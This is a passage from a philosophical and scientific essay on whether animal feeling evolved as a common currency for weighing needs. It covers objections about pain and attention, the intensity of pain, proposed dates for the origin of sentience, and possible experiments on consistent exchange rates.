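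This supports premise 2 more directly than the hidden faces do, if the program feels nothing. Berg, who thinks learning is a felt process, would dispute that the program feels nothing, and nobody has a test that could settle the question. The comparison also shows only that an unfelt currency can exist, not that evolution could easily have produced one with the materials it had. The worm is better evidence that evolution could have done so, if its circuit is unfelt.

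Language models provide weaker evidence, whichever way they behave. A model that gave up points in a game to avoid something described as pain would appear to make a motivational trade-off. But its training text contains many descriptions of people avoiding pain, so it could be imitating them. Imitation of text can't explain why hermit crabs gave up their shells when shocked.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim's comparison creates a problem for their own account too, because the program's scoring counts as valuation by their definition. To explain why the mouse feels and the program doesn't, they need to say what else the mouse's valuation involves. Integrating many senses and bodily states might be part of the answer, but a larger program could also do that.

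### Is felt valuation really an extra?

Pober treats felt and unfelt affect as rivals that do the same job. One reply is that feeling may be valuation itself, when a nervous system organises it in a certain way. The heat of water in a kettle is the fast movement of its molecules, so it makes no sense to ask what the heat adds to that movement. Similarly, if the mouse's fear is a particular way of giving danger priority, then any animal that valued danger in exactly that way would be afraid, and no unfeeling rival could have the same organisation.

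This answer is incomplete. The simulated mouse values things too, and most people who give this reply don't want to say that it feels. So they have to identify which kind of organisation matters and explain why selection favoured it over simpler kinds. Pober's question then becomes one about mechanisms, which biologists can at least investigate. For instance, they could ask whether an animal needs that organisation to choose well in unfamiliar situations.

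Pober considers a version of this suggestion, that value has to be available to the whole animal because the whole animal makes the choice. Pober replies that decisions often depend on processes people aren't conscious of. That is true, but it shows only that some influences on a choice can stay unconscious, not that all of them could or that an animal would choose equally well if they did.

Felt valuation might be better at dealing with novelty. The gambling experiment gives this some support. Pessiglione and colleagues say that players would have learned visible symbols in one or two trials, but with hidden symbols they were still wrong more than a third of the time after many trials. A mouse that learned about weasels that slowly would probably be killed before the learning could help it. But hiding a symbol also gives the brain less information about it, which alone could slow learning.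 The players were also still aware of how good it was to win, even though they were unaware of the symbols, so the experiment tests the effect of conscious sight more than that of felt value.

An animal that plans needs some signals that move it to act without a further reason, but this doesn't show that it has to feel them. A planner might look for food because it needs energy, and want energy because it needs to survive, but unless something matters to it in itself, this chain of reasons will never give it a reason to act. Severe pain seems to end the chain, because nobody in agony needs a further reason to want it to stop. But a chess program chooses moves without needing a reason to win, because its designers connected its scores to its moves. Natural selection could have connected an unfelt signal to an animal's muscles in much the same way.

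The weakest premise in Pober's case is that felt affect uses more resources than unfelt affect. Nobody has measured how much energy or how many neurons feeling adds, and whether it adds any depends on how brains produce it. Antonio Damasio thinks that core affective processes deep in the brain are unconscious and become conscious only by interacting with the cortex. If so, the unfelt version is simpler and Pober is probably right. Jaak Panksepp thought that the brainstem generates affects that are conscious from the start, and that they couldn't assign value if they were unconscious. On his view, the simplest form of affect is already felt, and an unfelt form might need extra machinery or be impossible.

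Without the premise about resources, Pober loses one argument that the unfelt currency came first but keeps the argument from storage. The weaker conclusion still holds, which is that if an unfelt currency was available to early animals, their need for a currency doesn't explain why they felt. On Panksepp's view, animals had no unfelt alternative, which would undermine even this conclusion. Pober agrees that Veit's theory could be repaired by showing what an animal gains from having a conscious currency, and suggests looking at the role of feelings in agency. Alonso's hypothesis needs the same repair, unless the reply about organisation makes it unnecessary.

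### What if there are no private qualities to explain?

The philosophers Keith Frankish and François Kammerer deny that experiences have phenomenal properties, the private and indescribable qualities that much of this debate assumes they have. They think the brain misrepresents its own states as having such qualities. On their view, people still scream and take painkillers when they are hurt, and something in them really does make the injury matter. But there is no additional inner quality that this process could have lacked while everything else stayed the same.

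In claim 4, "the currency is felt" might then mean that hunger and fear influence attention, memory and choice in the ways that lead people to call a state a feeling. It couldn't mean that they have private qualities, because nothing would have them. Pober's objection would also change, because a felt and an unfelt currency couldn't differ only in a hidden quality. Any difference between them would be in their organisation or in what they do, and selection could act on it.

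When a reader raised Frankish's and Kammerer's work with him, Alonso replied that his use of "sentience" doesn't depend on the traditional idea of phenomenal properties. He said welfare depends on whether an animal has states that make its situation better or worse for it. Someone who accepts Frankish's view can still keep Alonso's distinction between felt and unfelt control, but has to define it by what each kind of control does.

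This question is harder to answer for a mouse than for a person. People talk about their feelings and puzzle over them, which is evidence that their brains represent their own states as having special qualities. A mouse might compare food, cold and weasels on a common scale without representing the scale itself. Whether its hunger should still count as a feeling would then depend on which of hunger's effects in people matter most, and people who deny that phenomenal properties exist could disagree about which those are.

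## Does intense pain help an animal weigh its options?

Pain often makes choosing harder, but if the mouse compares food with danger by how they feel, its feelings should make choosing easier. On Cabanac's theory, someone who stubs a toe while hurrying to an appointment can compare how bad the pain feels with how much they want to be on time. Brown and Birch ask whether the person instead needs willpower just to keep the appointment in mind. They also suggest that someone weighing the risks of a medical procedure would hardly decide better in pain than if they knew about the problem only from scans.

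Simon Brown had raised this objection in a 2022 commentary on pain in crustaceans. He suggested that pain may capture attention and suppress competing needs, which would make genuine trade-offs harder. He also thought it isn't clear whether even humans have a felt common currency. The two points are independent, since people might have a felt currency that severe pain stops them from using, or they might think clearly in pain but choose without any common scale.

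The doubt about humans draws on Hayden and Niv's case against economic values in the brain, so it challenges both claim 3, that animals have a common currency, and claim 4, that the currency is felt. The objection about attention is mainly a problem for claim 5, because selection is unlikely to have favoured feeling as a way of comparing options if feeling interferes with the comparison.

Suppose the mouse has a thorn in its paw. If pain is part of a common currency, the mouse might score the nuts at 6, the cold at minus 3 and the pain of walking at minus 5. The total is minus 2, so it stays in. Twice as many nuts would bring the total to plus 4 and send it out. But if pain works by excluding other things from attention, the mouse may stay in because it has stopped attending to the nuts, and doubling them would make no difference.

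Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, point out that the hermit crab experiments fit both accounts. A stronger shock could give escape more weight in the crab's decision, or it could gradually narrow the crab's attention to escape. In the second case, crabs would tolerate stronger shocks in a good shell because a good shell attracts more of their attention.

The two accounts may apply at different intensities. Balasko and Cabanac's rats made smooth trade-offs, but a cold tunnel causes fairly mild discomfort. The much older experiments with electric shocks produced abrupt switches, as one would expect if strong pain shut out everything else. The two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a suggestion.

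### What pain does to attention

In experiments that Brown and Birch cite, pain made people worse at telling high tones from low ones. It also disrupted a memory task in which people watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter two places back. The threat of worse pain strengthened some of these effects. For a few hundred milliseconds after an emotional image appears, people can also miss things they would otherwise see, though this may be partly because the image stands out rather than because it is pleasant or unpleasant.

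Poor performance on these tasks is weak evidence against a common currency, because an experimenter's tones don't matter much to someone in pain. If the pain is worth minus 8 and a good score is worth plus 2, a person who compared them sensibly would attend to the pain. Support for Brown's objection would have to come from cases in which pain distorts a choice that the person has good reason to get right.

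Brown and Birch report that people in pain give too much weight to stopping it, even compared with other pains they might have later. They also take more risks and more strongly prefer immediate rewards. But a common currency ought to make it easy to compare one pain with another. An animal might have reason to favour relief now, since it may not live long enough to feel the later pain, though that wouldn't explain why being in pain changes the weighting unless the injury is a sign that the animal may die soon.

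Present pain doesn't always count for most, though. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) gave people choices between different numbers of painful shocks at different times. People often seem to prefer to get pain over with, as if waiting for it were unpleasant too, although standard theories predict that they will put it off. According to Brown and Birch, people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller amount later. A felt currency can explain this. If six shocks now score 6 for unpleasantness, and five shocks later score 5 plus 2 for the dread, taking six now makes sense.

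### The price of pain

Researchers can price pain by offering people money to accept it. *The price of pain* (Slimani, Rainville and Roy, 2018) paired electric shocks to the ankle, from barely painful to the most a person would tolerate, with 16 offers from $0 to $5. If pain were a stable currency, the same shock should feel about equally bad and have about the same price whatever the alternative.

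In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 volunteers moderate pain in two situations. The pain felt bad when it was the worst possible outcome, but the volunteers rated it as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. Cabanac's alliesthesia, in which the body's needs change how pleasant a stimulus feels, can't easily explain this, because the alternative had changed rather than those needs.

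A feeling that shifts like this can still rank the options currently available, but it is a poor guide to remembered ones. Someone who relied on how the moderate pain had felt might later choose it over a milder pain that had felt bad only because the alternative was no pain. The people in Palminteri's experiment who preferred a punishing option to a rewarding one made a similar mistake. A defender of the felt currency could reply that the pain felt just as bad, but that the volunteers also felt relief at escaping something worse. A single rating of the pain's pleasantness would combine the two.

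Making a trade can also change how strong the pain seems, so for some people the amount of pain isn't fixed before they decide. In *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception*, people accepted or refused electric shocks that came with gains or losses of money, and this made the shocks feel more or less intense. The size of the change depended on how willing the person was to take shocks for money, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.40 (0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium). There was almost no change for people who preferred to avoid the shocks (0.04).

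How much people will pay to reduce pain also depends on whose pain it is. *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* reports on 63 pairs of people in which one person could bid money to reduce pain. The average bid was 8.06 units for the bidder's own pain, 9.30 for a loved one's and 9.53 for a stranger's. The gap between self and stranger is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Bidders couldn't feel the stranger's pain, so their bids must have reflected something else, such as guilt or a wish to be fair. Bids are therefore a less direct test of the felt currency than the volunteers' ratings of moderate pain.

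### Distorted prices

*Felt unpleasantness* (2021) takes almost the opposite view to Brown's. It holds that an unpleasant feeling pushes an animal towards some action, but that other considerations can outweigh it. Unlike reflexes, such feelings can be traded off flexibly against one another, so the animal deals with its needs in a sensible order. This seems right for ordinary hunger and cold, but less convincing for agony.

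Brown and Birch suggest two ways pain could disrupt thinking and still help with trade-offs. The first is that people choose either deliberately or through an older process driven by feelings. In the older process, pain might make an animal give up a sugary reward and attend to the cold, more urgently as the cold got worse. Deliberate control probably evolved late, so crabs may have only the older process. If so, the effect of pain on people's memory for letters has little bearing on crabs.

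This answers the objection that pain can only interfere with weighing options, but it doesn't show that an animal has to feel the push to act, since *C. elegans* may turn back from fructose without feeling anything.

Their other suggestion is that pain only partly suppresses competing feelings, which would leave a common currency with "distorted prices". Suppose resting its injured paw is worth 4 to the mouse and the nuts are worth 6, but pain halves the weight the mouse gives to food. The nuts then count for only 3, and the mouse rests when it should have gone out. If it is starving and the nuts are worth 10, they count for 5 and it goes out. The mouse chooses wrongly only when the nuts are worth between 4 and 8. It would still compare its options on one scale, and an experimenter would still see it make trade-offs.

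Distorted valuations make claim 4 easier to defend but claim 5 harder. An unfelt currency without the distortion would lead to more correct choices, so a defender has to explain why selection favoured a felt one. An injured animal may do better by dealing with the injury quickly than by weighing everything evenly. But then pain's advantage would come from being fast and hard to ignore rather than from making valuations accurate.

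Pain seems to be worth having despite its drawbacks. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has compared the welfare of different species, notes that people born unable to feel pain almost always die young. However, they may also lack damage signals that the body responds to without any feeling, so their early deaths don't show that the feeling of pain itself is what protects everyone else.

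### How bad can it get, and how finely can an animal tell?

To serve as a common currency, feelings must have different values for different needs, but they don't obviously have to include agony. Alonso and Schuck-Paim distinguish the range of pain, which is how bad it can get, from its resolution, which is how many levels of it an animal can tell apart. An animal could gain more levels by dividing its existing range more finely or by extending the range to include worse pain.

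The table compares three imaginary scales. The numbers show how bad each need feels, and 100 is the worst pain a person can have.

| Need | Wide range, ten levels | Narrow range, ten levels | Wide range, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight chill | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Serious thirst | 60 | 6 | 100 |
| Suffocation | 100 | 10 | 100 |

On both ten-level scales, suffocation comes first, thirst second and the chill last. An animal with the narrow scale would therefore put breathing first without ever feeling more than a tenth of the worst human pain. The two-level scale includes extreme pain, but it has too few levels to give suffocation and thirst different values, so the animal can't use it to choose between them.

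The narrow scale works only if pleasures are mild too. If food could still give the animal 50 units of pleasure, and suffocating felt like minus 10, the animal might keep eating while it suffocated.

Rethink Priorities doubts that any species has only extremely faint feelings, because they would motivate it poorly. It considers the reply that faint feelings could be enough if all the competing ones were faint too, but objects that intensity and motivation normally rise together. That is true within one animal, but it doesn't follow that an insect's strongest motive must feel as bad as a person's. Rethink Priorities also thinks it unlikely that any species has only extremely strong feelings, because they would be too distracting. Brown's objection supports this last point.

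Range and resolution can vary independently, so a simple animal whose pain has few levels might feel it mildly or severely. Alonso guesses that the first sentient animals felt it mildly, and that stronger and more finely graded feelings came later. But he doubts that a mouse's worst pain is much milder than a primate's, because he thinks the large differences between their brains are mostly in cognition rather than feeling.

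### An alarm louder than it needs to be

Even if a narrow scale of feeling can put needs in the right order, some animals can feel agony. Alonso and Schuck-Paim suggest that such extreme pain may work as an override. When failing to respond would be disastrous, an animal may have to abandon food, a mate or its territory at once, and extreme pain could suppress those motives more reliably than mild pain. But they don't think an override requires extreme pain, since a reflex could trigger the escape without any feeling, or a mild feeling could do so if the animal's threshold for acting were low enough.

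An override is close to what Brown describes, because it removes competing needs from the comparison. So extreme pain might be useful because it stops the animal from weighing its options. But an override that was too strong would be dangerous. A mouse with a broken leg still has to run from a weasel, and it can't if the pain keeps it from attending to anything else.

In a discussion with Alonso, Jim Buhler questioned whether the extra intensity needs an explanation. Once pain is strong enough to make an animal act, any further intensity could be due to chance. Buhler imagined two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred, who feel pain only when they are about to starve. Dolores's pain is severe and Mildred's is mild, but both put finding food before everything else. They should survive equally well, so natural selection would favor neither.

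One might object that Dolores would be so preoccupied with starving that she would forget to drink. Buhler answered that Mildred would forget too, since she feels only hunger. It is also not known whether severe pain takes more energy to produce than mild pain. Alonso accepted that the extra intensity could be neutral in this case, but pointed out that very intense feelings may involve more of the brain and body.

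Buhler also raised false alarms as a difficulty for his own suggestion. Suppose Mildred loses 1 minute of feeding to each false alarm and Dolores loses 5, because her pain is more severe and takes longer to get over. After 20 false alarms, Mildred has lost 20 minutes and Dolores has lost 100. If more intense pain disrupts attention for longer, as this example assumes, the extra intensity is neutral only when the emergency is real and nothing else matters.

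But the disruption might depend on how close a pain is to the top of the animal's own scale, rather than on how bad it feels in human terms. In that case Mildred's mild pain would disrupt her as much as Dolores's agony disrupts Dolores, even during false alarms. They would behave identically, so natural selection would not favor either one, and an experimenter watching them could not tell which was in agony.

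## When did feeling begin, and was there a threshold?

Alonso's hypothesis doesn't include a date for the first feelings. Other researchers have proposed dates from more than 500 million years ago, when the first vertebrates appeared, to about 200 million years ago, when early mammals already existed. The date matters because animals must have managed without feeling until then. The pre-sentient ancestor may have been something like a worm if feeling is as old as fish, but could probably do most of what a lizard can if feeling evolved with warm blood.

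### Brains that map the world

According to *Gut consciousness* (2026), the prevailing view among people who have worked out a detailed answer, though they use quite different criteria, is that feeling began in the Cambrian, when most major animal groups first appear as fossils.

Feinberg and Mallatt (2013), in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, looked for brains that contain sensory maps. In a mouse, for example, neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the brain, and several levels of processing preserve this order. Feinberg and Mallatt think such maps produce mental images. All living vertebrates have these maps, so their common ancestor probably had them too, more than 520 million years ago.

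*Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (2020) extends the argument from vertebrates to arthropods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Judging by their living relatives, the Cambrian members of these groups travelled widely to find food and mates, which would have required an image of their surroundings. The three groups are only distantly related and developed complex brains separately, so consciousness would have arisen at least three times. The date for cephalopods is the least certain. Their earliest fossils are about 490 million years old, according to *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* (2020), and Feinberg leaves open whether those animals were sentient or sentience began later, in the ancestor of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

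In *Neurobiological emergentism*, Feinberg uses a small marine animal called amphioxus as a model of what came before sentient vertebrates. It is fish-shaped, about 5 centimetres long, and has perhaps 20,000 neurons in its brain. The larva has a single eye at the front, which is probably too simple to form an image. Touching an amphioxus on the snout makes it flee, and signals from the eye help regulate the escape. So on this view, the pre-sentient ancestor could already combine two senses to control one action.

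Maps are evidence of experiences such as seeing a colour, which Feinberg counts as sentience even if it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The common-currency hypothesis is about feelings such as pain, hunger and emotion, which he says don't need such precise maps and depend on different brain structures. His evidence for these feelings is circuits that respond to good and bad things, but such circuits might work without producing any feeling.

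### Open-ended learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka arrive at a similar date by asking what animals can learn. They borrowed their method from Tibor Gánti, a chemist who studied the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but most accept a list of features, such as metabolism and reproduction, that together are enough for something to be alive. Gánti looked for one ability that could have evolved only in something with all of those features, and chose heredity that can vary almost without limit, as it does with DNA.

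Ginsburg and Jablonka list eight features of consciousness, including selective attention, flexible evaluation and the integration of information over time. Their single marker for it is unlimited associative learning, which they define with Birch by five abilities in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020). A mouse might meet a new kind of beetle that is striped, smells of vinegar and rattles, then squirts acid a few seconds after the rattling stops. A mouse with all five abilities can learn about the beetle even though it is new. It can learn to avoid the combination of stripes and a vinegar smell, though either alone is harmless. It can connect the rattle with the acid despite the gap between them. It can then learn that the beetles are found on a certain plant, and avoid the plant although no plant has ever hurt it. If the beetles run out of acid in autumn,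 it can quickly learn to eat them.

Researchers have found several of these abilities in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but as of 2020 they had always studied them separately. They had also found evidence of most of them in honeybees and fruit flies. Birch and colleagues therefore conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their close relatives have the whole set, which suggests that it evolved three separate times. They think sea slugs and nematodes lack it, but only tentatively, because pond snails, for instance, are capable of a simple version of the learning in which an animal learns about the plant from the beetle.

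The marker gives a latest possible date for when feeling began. On this account, an animal that has the marker is probably conscious, but one that lacks it might be conscious too, so the marker can't establish that any ancestor learned without feeling.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, come close to Alonso's idea when they describe what this learning is for. A conscious animal can combine memories of its past actions with its present bodily state, and reprioritize its needs as conditions change. But they think feeling consists of the processes that make such learning possible, so the rich kind of learning and integration couldn't have come before feeling. In their view, Claim 1 would be true only of simpler abilities, such as learning that one smell means food.

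An animal that learns from partial clues will have false alarms, so our mouse might run from every rattle it hears. Jablonka and Ginsburg think such needless suffering was worst in the first conscious animals, before their descendants evolved better ways of forgetting. Alonso guesses instead that those animals had only mild feelings. The two views are equally speculative, because we can't tell from fossils how much an animal suffered.

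### Fever in lizards and fish

In *The Emergence of Consciousness in Phylogeny*, Cabanac, Cabanac and Parent (2009) propose that consciousness began in early amniotes, the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals. They describe consciousness as a common mental pathway, or common currency, that uses pleasure and displeasure to improve behaviour. They list several traits they think began with amniotes, including play, learning to avoid a taste that made the animal ill, and getting a fever when upset.

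Stress raises the body temperature of many birds and mammals. Cold-blooded animals can raise theirs only by moving somewhere warmer. In Cabanac's experiments, lizards sought more warmth after gentle handling, while frogs and goldfish didn't. Handling also raised the lizards' heart rates from about 70 to 110 beats a minute but didn't significantly change the frogs' heart rates.

Rey, Huntingford and colleagues (2015), in *Fish can show emotional fever*, thought the goldfish test was unfair because the fish could choose only between 34 and 37 °C, and goldfish prefer 26 to 30 °C. They gave zebrafish a row of six connected chambers ranging from 18 to 35 °C. They held three groups of about 12 fish in a net for 15 minutes and left three other groups alone. For the next four hours, the netted fish spent more time in the warmer chambers than the undisturbed fish, enough to raise their body temperature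 by an estimated 2 to 4 °C.

Key, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2017), in *Problems with equating thermal preference with 'emotional fever' and sentience*, disputed this, arguing that the fish might simply have been getting away from where the net had been. The effect was also small. On average, about four of the 12 netted fish were in the two hottest chambers, compared with about three of the undisturbed ones.

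Researchers at St Andrews then netted fish in two kinds of tank, one with a range of temperatures and one at about 28 °C throughout. If stressed fish seek warmth, they should spread out differently in the two tanks, but *No experimental evidence of stress induced hyperthermia in zebrafish* (2019) reports no difference. In a second experiment, netted fish briefly showed less preference for warm water than undisturbed fish.

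Fish may not get this kind of fever, but that is weak evidence that they feel nothing. An animal could presumably be frightened without its temperature rising, and a rise isn't a reliable sign of distress, since rats' brains also warm up during sexual encounters. Lacalli notes that many people would accept any vertebrate with a neocortex, or an equivalent structure, as possibly conscious. That criterion also puts the origin of feeling among the reptiles, without relying on fever. But fish make trade-offs too, so Cabanac's theory of pleasure fits an earlier origin better.

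### Warm blood

Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, proposes the latest date. He suspects that sentience arrived only with mammals and birds, about 200 million years ago, and that frogs, bees and octopuses feel nothing.

Humphrey's model for these animals is a monkey called Helen. His supervisor had removed the main visual area of her cortex, and at first she seemed completely blind. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, using an older visual pathway that frogs also have. People with blindsight report no visual experience, so Humphrey infers that Helen had none, and that a frog catching an ant has none either. In old films, he also noticed Helen hesitating between two ways around an obstacle. He concludes that an animal can choose between alternatives without being sentient.

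Helen had lost her visual experience, but she still had her hunger and the pleasure of eating a peanut, and these may have been why she reached for the peanuts at all. A better model for an unfeeling frog would be an animal that had lost all its pleasures and pains and still chose well.

Humphrey suggests that sensations began as bodily responses to stimulation. Animals later stopped making the movements, but their brains kept sending the commands, redirecting them to the areas that receive signals from the senses. This created a loop in which activity could circulate and settle into a stable pattern, and Humphrey thinks animals experience some of these patterns as sensations. Warm blood would have helped because nerves conduct about 5% faster for each extra degree. At 37 °C they conduct about 2.9 times as fast as at 15 °C (1.05²²), which shortens the delay in the loop.

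But a basking lizard can get about as warm as a mammal, so its loops should be fast enough for at least part of the day. Humphrey's other reason is that warm-blooded animals could be active almost anywhere at any time, and so had more use for a sense of self. He looks for signs of a sense of self in behaviour, such as seeking out sensations for their own sake or understanding what others feel. A dog may do better than a frog on these tests, but hunger can feel bad to an animal that has no sense of self.

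### Does the hypothesis favour a date?

The table compares the four proposals. Humphrey's probably implies two origins, because biologists generally think that mammals and birds became warm-blooded separately.

| Proposal | First animals to feel | Origins | What their ancestors could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Mallatt | Early vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods | At least three | Combine simple senses to escape danger |
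| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Much the same groups | Probably three | Learn simple associations |
| Cabanac | Early amniotes | One | Most of what an amphibian can |
| Humphrey | Mammals and birds | Probably two | Choose between alternatives, as Helen did |

All four leave room for some learning before feeling, as claim 1 requires, but they differ over how long animals lived without feeling. Feinberg dates the first pre-sentient animals with nervous systems to about 570 million years ago and the first sentient ones to between 560 and 520 million years ago, a gap of 10 to 50 million years. If Humphrey is right, the gap is about 370 million years. Animals would then have balanced food against danger for all that time using an unfelt common currency or none at all, and it would be hard to argue that feeling evolved because they needed a common currency.

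The hypothesis best fits an early origin of feeling. A common scale should have become useful once animals had versatile bodies and many kinds of conflict to settle. This is roughly why Veit connects felt valuation with the Cambrian.

A Cambrian date for the origin of feeling is not evidence that feeling evolved as a common currency. Researchers get such dates by choosing a sign of feeling, finding out which living animals have it, and working back to a common ancestor. Someone who already believes in a felt currency is likely to choose flexible valuation as the sign, and will then get an early date. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) argues that evolutionary reasoning alone can't adequately test theories of what consciousness does, and that the main evidence has to come from experiments on people and other living animals.

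Counting the origins of feeling raises the same problem. A trait that evolves three times is unlikely to be an accident, so three origins would be evidence that selection favoured feeling. But octopuses count as one of the three only if they feel, which is disputed.

### Alonso and Grilo on the threshold

None of these dates is precise enough to show whether feeling began suddenly. Alonso argued about this with Vasco Grilo, the reader whose questions led him to state the hypothesis. Alonso thinks that the evidence for feeling and the capacities that support it come in degrees, but that an animal at a given moment either feels something or doesn't. Grilo thinks the physical world varies continuously, so any sharp line between sentient and non-sentient animals must be a human convention.

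Alonso began with the example of a planet that astronomers suspect orbits a distant star. They may be 20% or 99% confident that it exists, but it either exists or it doesn't. Grilo replied that people also have to decide what counts as a planet. If a body is just below the required mass, adding one kilogram could make it a planet without changing anything important.

Alonso and Grilo used the planet example for different purposes. Alonso wanted to show that uncertain evidence doesn't make the fact itself uncertain, and he was right. If a coin is under one of two cups, you may be 50% sure that it is under the left one, but the coin isn't half under that cup. Grilo pointed out that not every question has such a definite answer, and the planet example doesn't show whether the question of sentience has one.

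Grilo also asked whether someone who knew every physical fact about an animal would know whether it was sentient. Alonso said yes, provided they also had an adequate account of which kinds of biological organisation produce feeling. The nematode illustrates why that account matters, because its neurons have been mapped and people still disagree about whether it feels anything.

Alonso appealed to exaptation to explain how gradual evolution could produce a sudden change. A very small change, or even a new environment, might have given existing brain circuits the role of producing feelings. That is possible, but exaptation can also be gradual. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly, and there are many stages between falling slowly and flying well.

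His other example was the nerve impulse. A typical neuron at rest has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. If incoming signals raise this to about −55, the neuron fires and the voltage briefly rises to about +40. A rise of 14 millivolts fades away, while a rise of 16 triggers a swing of more than 100. Grilo answered that the voltage still varies continuously, so people have to decide how big a swing counts as firing.

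He is right about the voltage, but swings of intermediate size are rare, so most reasonable definitions would count the same events. Humphrey thinks feeling depends on a process that switches on like this. If so, feeling could have begun abruptly even if brains changed gradually. The patterns in his loops are all-or-nothing, and he suggests that sensations could have acquired their felt quality within a few hundred generations. Alonso acknowledged that the voltage example shows only that such an abrupt beginning is possible.

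### A line without a jump

Grilo accepted that a small physical difference could start a new process, but he found it implausible that an arbitrarily small difference could separate an animal that feels from one that doesn't. If sentience is necessary for moral consideration, only one of two almost identical animals would then matter morally.

Feeling could begin at a definite threshold and still increase smoothly from zero. Suppose we could measure the relevant organisation of a brain with a single number, and that the strongest feeling an animal can have is the amount by which its number exceeds 50. An animal at 49 would feel nothing, one at 50.01 could have feelings of strength up to 0.01, and one at 60 could have feelings of strength up to 10. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) describes a "minimal threshold" view of this kind, on which even a small amount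 of consciousness is enough to be conscious.

This also makes the moral problem less serious. If animals matter in proportion to how much they can feel, an animal at 50.01 matters only slightly more than one at 49.99. Alonso instead answered that his test for sentience isn't meant to assign moral value.

Feeling in real brains may not have an exact starting point. Birch and colleagues expect the boundary of consciousness to be vague, like the boundary of life. A bacterium is alive and a sugar molecule isn't, but some simple chemical systems are hard to classify. On this view, which differs from both Alonso's and Grilo's, there is no exact threshold, but the difference between clear cases is real rather than a convention.

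Borderline cases of sentience are hard to imagine, which is one reason to doubt that they exist. Even a very faint pain is still a pain. *Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* (2014) argues that, from a person's own point of view, they are either aware of something or not, and only the amount they are aware of varies. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* (2017) takes people's unclear experiences as some support for the idea that consciousness is graded. But unclear experiences are still experiences, so they are compatible with a sharp line between some experience and none. The difficulty of imagining a borderline case isn't decisive either, because people can examine their experience only when they are clearly having some.

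### The hypothesis without a threshold

The common-currency hypothesis requires a stage before feeling and a stage with it, but not a sharp line between the two. The first animals on the way to sentience might have had states that were neither clearly felt nor clearly unfelt and that influenced only a few choices, such as whether to keep feeding when short of oxygen. In their descendants, these states could have become more clearly felt and come to cover hunger, cold and remembered places as well. Selection could have favoured each step if that step made the animals' choices slightly better. Veit, who also believes in a felt currency, thinks consciousness comes in varieties and degrees.

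The hypothesis does need the scale of feeling to reach zero somewhere. Birch and colleagues mention the view that all living things are conscious. If even bacteria feel slightly good or bad, no ancestor learned or remembered without feeling, and claim 1 is false. Feeling might still have become a common currency later. Grilo would prefer to give every organism some moral value, but this doesn't commit him to thinking they are all conscious, because he allows that an organism could matter morally without being sentient.

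## Which experiments could test the hypothesis?

It is easier to test whether an animal has a common scale (claim 3) than whether it feels that scale (claim 4), and researchers have already done some of the work on claim 3.

### Do the exchange rates agree?

If the mouse values food, warmth and safety on one scale, its trade-offs between them have to be consistent. To test this, researchers could offer it a beech nut in one chamber and some time on a heated pad in another, and adjust the time until the mouse chose each equally often. They could then compare warmth with time under cover in the same way. If the nut was worth 4 minutes of warmth, and those 4 minutes were worth 12 minutes under cover, then on a common scale the nut should also be worth 12 minutes under cover. Researchers could check this by offering that choice directly. They should use the same 4 minutes of warmth when comparing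 it with the nut and with cover, because 8 minutes of warmth may not be worth twice as much as 4.

A match would support claim 3. If the mouse regularly gave up the nut for only 5 minutes under cover, that would count against a single scale for all three goods, though two of them might still share a scale.

A match could also occur without a scale, if natural selection had tuned separate exchange rates until they agreed. Changing one of the mouse's needs would make the test harder to pass without a scale. If a night without food doubled the nut's value in warmth, the nut's value in cover should double too. Hunger might also make warmth more valuable, so the researchers would need to measure the rate between warmth and cover again.

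Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008) did the basic test with food in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*. They offered five monkeys different amounts of three foods, two foods at a time. In one session, a Cheerio was worth 0.9 pieces of dried pineapple, and a piece of pineapple was worth 2.4 Rice Krispies. A Cheerio should therefore have been worth about 2.2 Rice Krispies (0.9 × 2.4), and it was. The rates agreed in 23 of the 24 sessions in which the researchers could measure all three. But they counted rates as agreeing if the mismatch wasn't statistically significant, which made it easier for a monkey that chose erratically to pass.

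Worms also choose consistently. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, gave worms two kinds of bacteria at seven combinations of densities. A worm has to pump its throat more often to get the same amount of food when the bacteria are less dense. The worms' average choices never contradicted each other, but an animal choosing at random would have passed this test 87% of the time. The researchers then used the results to predict choices on a harder test, which a random chooser would pass only 6% of the time, and the predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time. Each worm faced only one combination, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual worm was consistent. If a nervous system of 302 neurons can produce choices like these, finding consistent exchange rates in a mouse would do little to test claim 4.

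The monkeys and worms chose only between foods, so testing the hypothesis would require the same experiment with food, warmth and danger. All three rates would also have to be measured with the animal in the same bodily state. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) found that monkeys' relative valuations of rewards changed as the monkeys consumed them. A mouse that filled up on nuts halfway through the experiment could therefore look inconsistent even if it used a common scale.

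### Present and remembered harm

According to Alonso, feeling puts a value on memories as well as on current signals. If it does this accurately, a bee should give about the same weight to a given amount of heat whether it remembers the heat or is sitting in it. Brown and Birch suggest comparing the two cases, because a bee might need more sugar to put up with heat it can feel than with heat it remembers.

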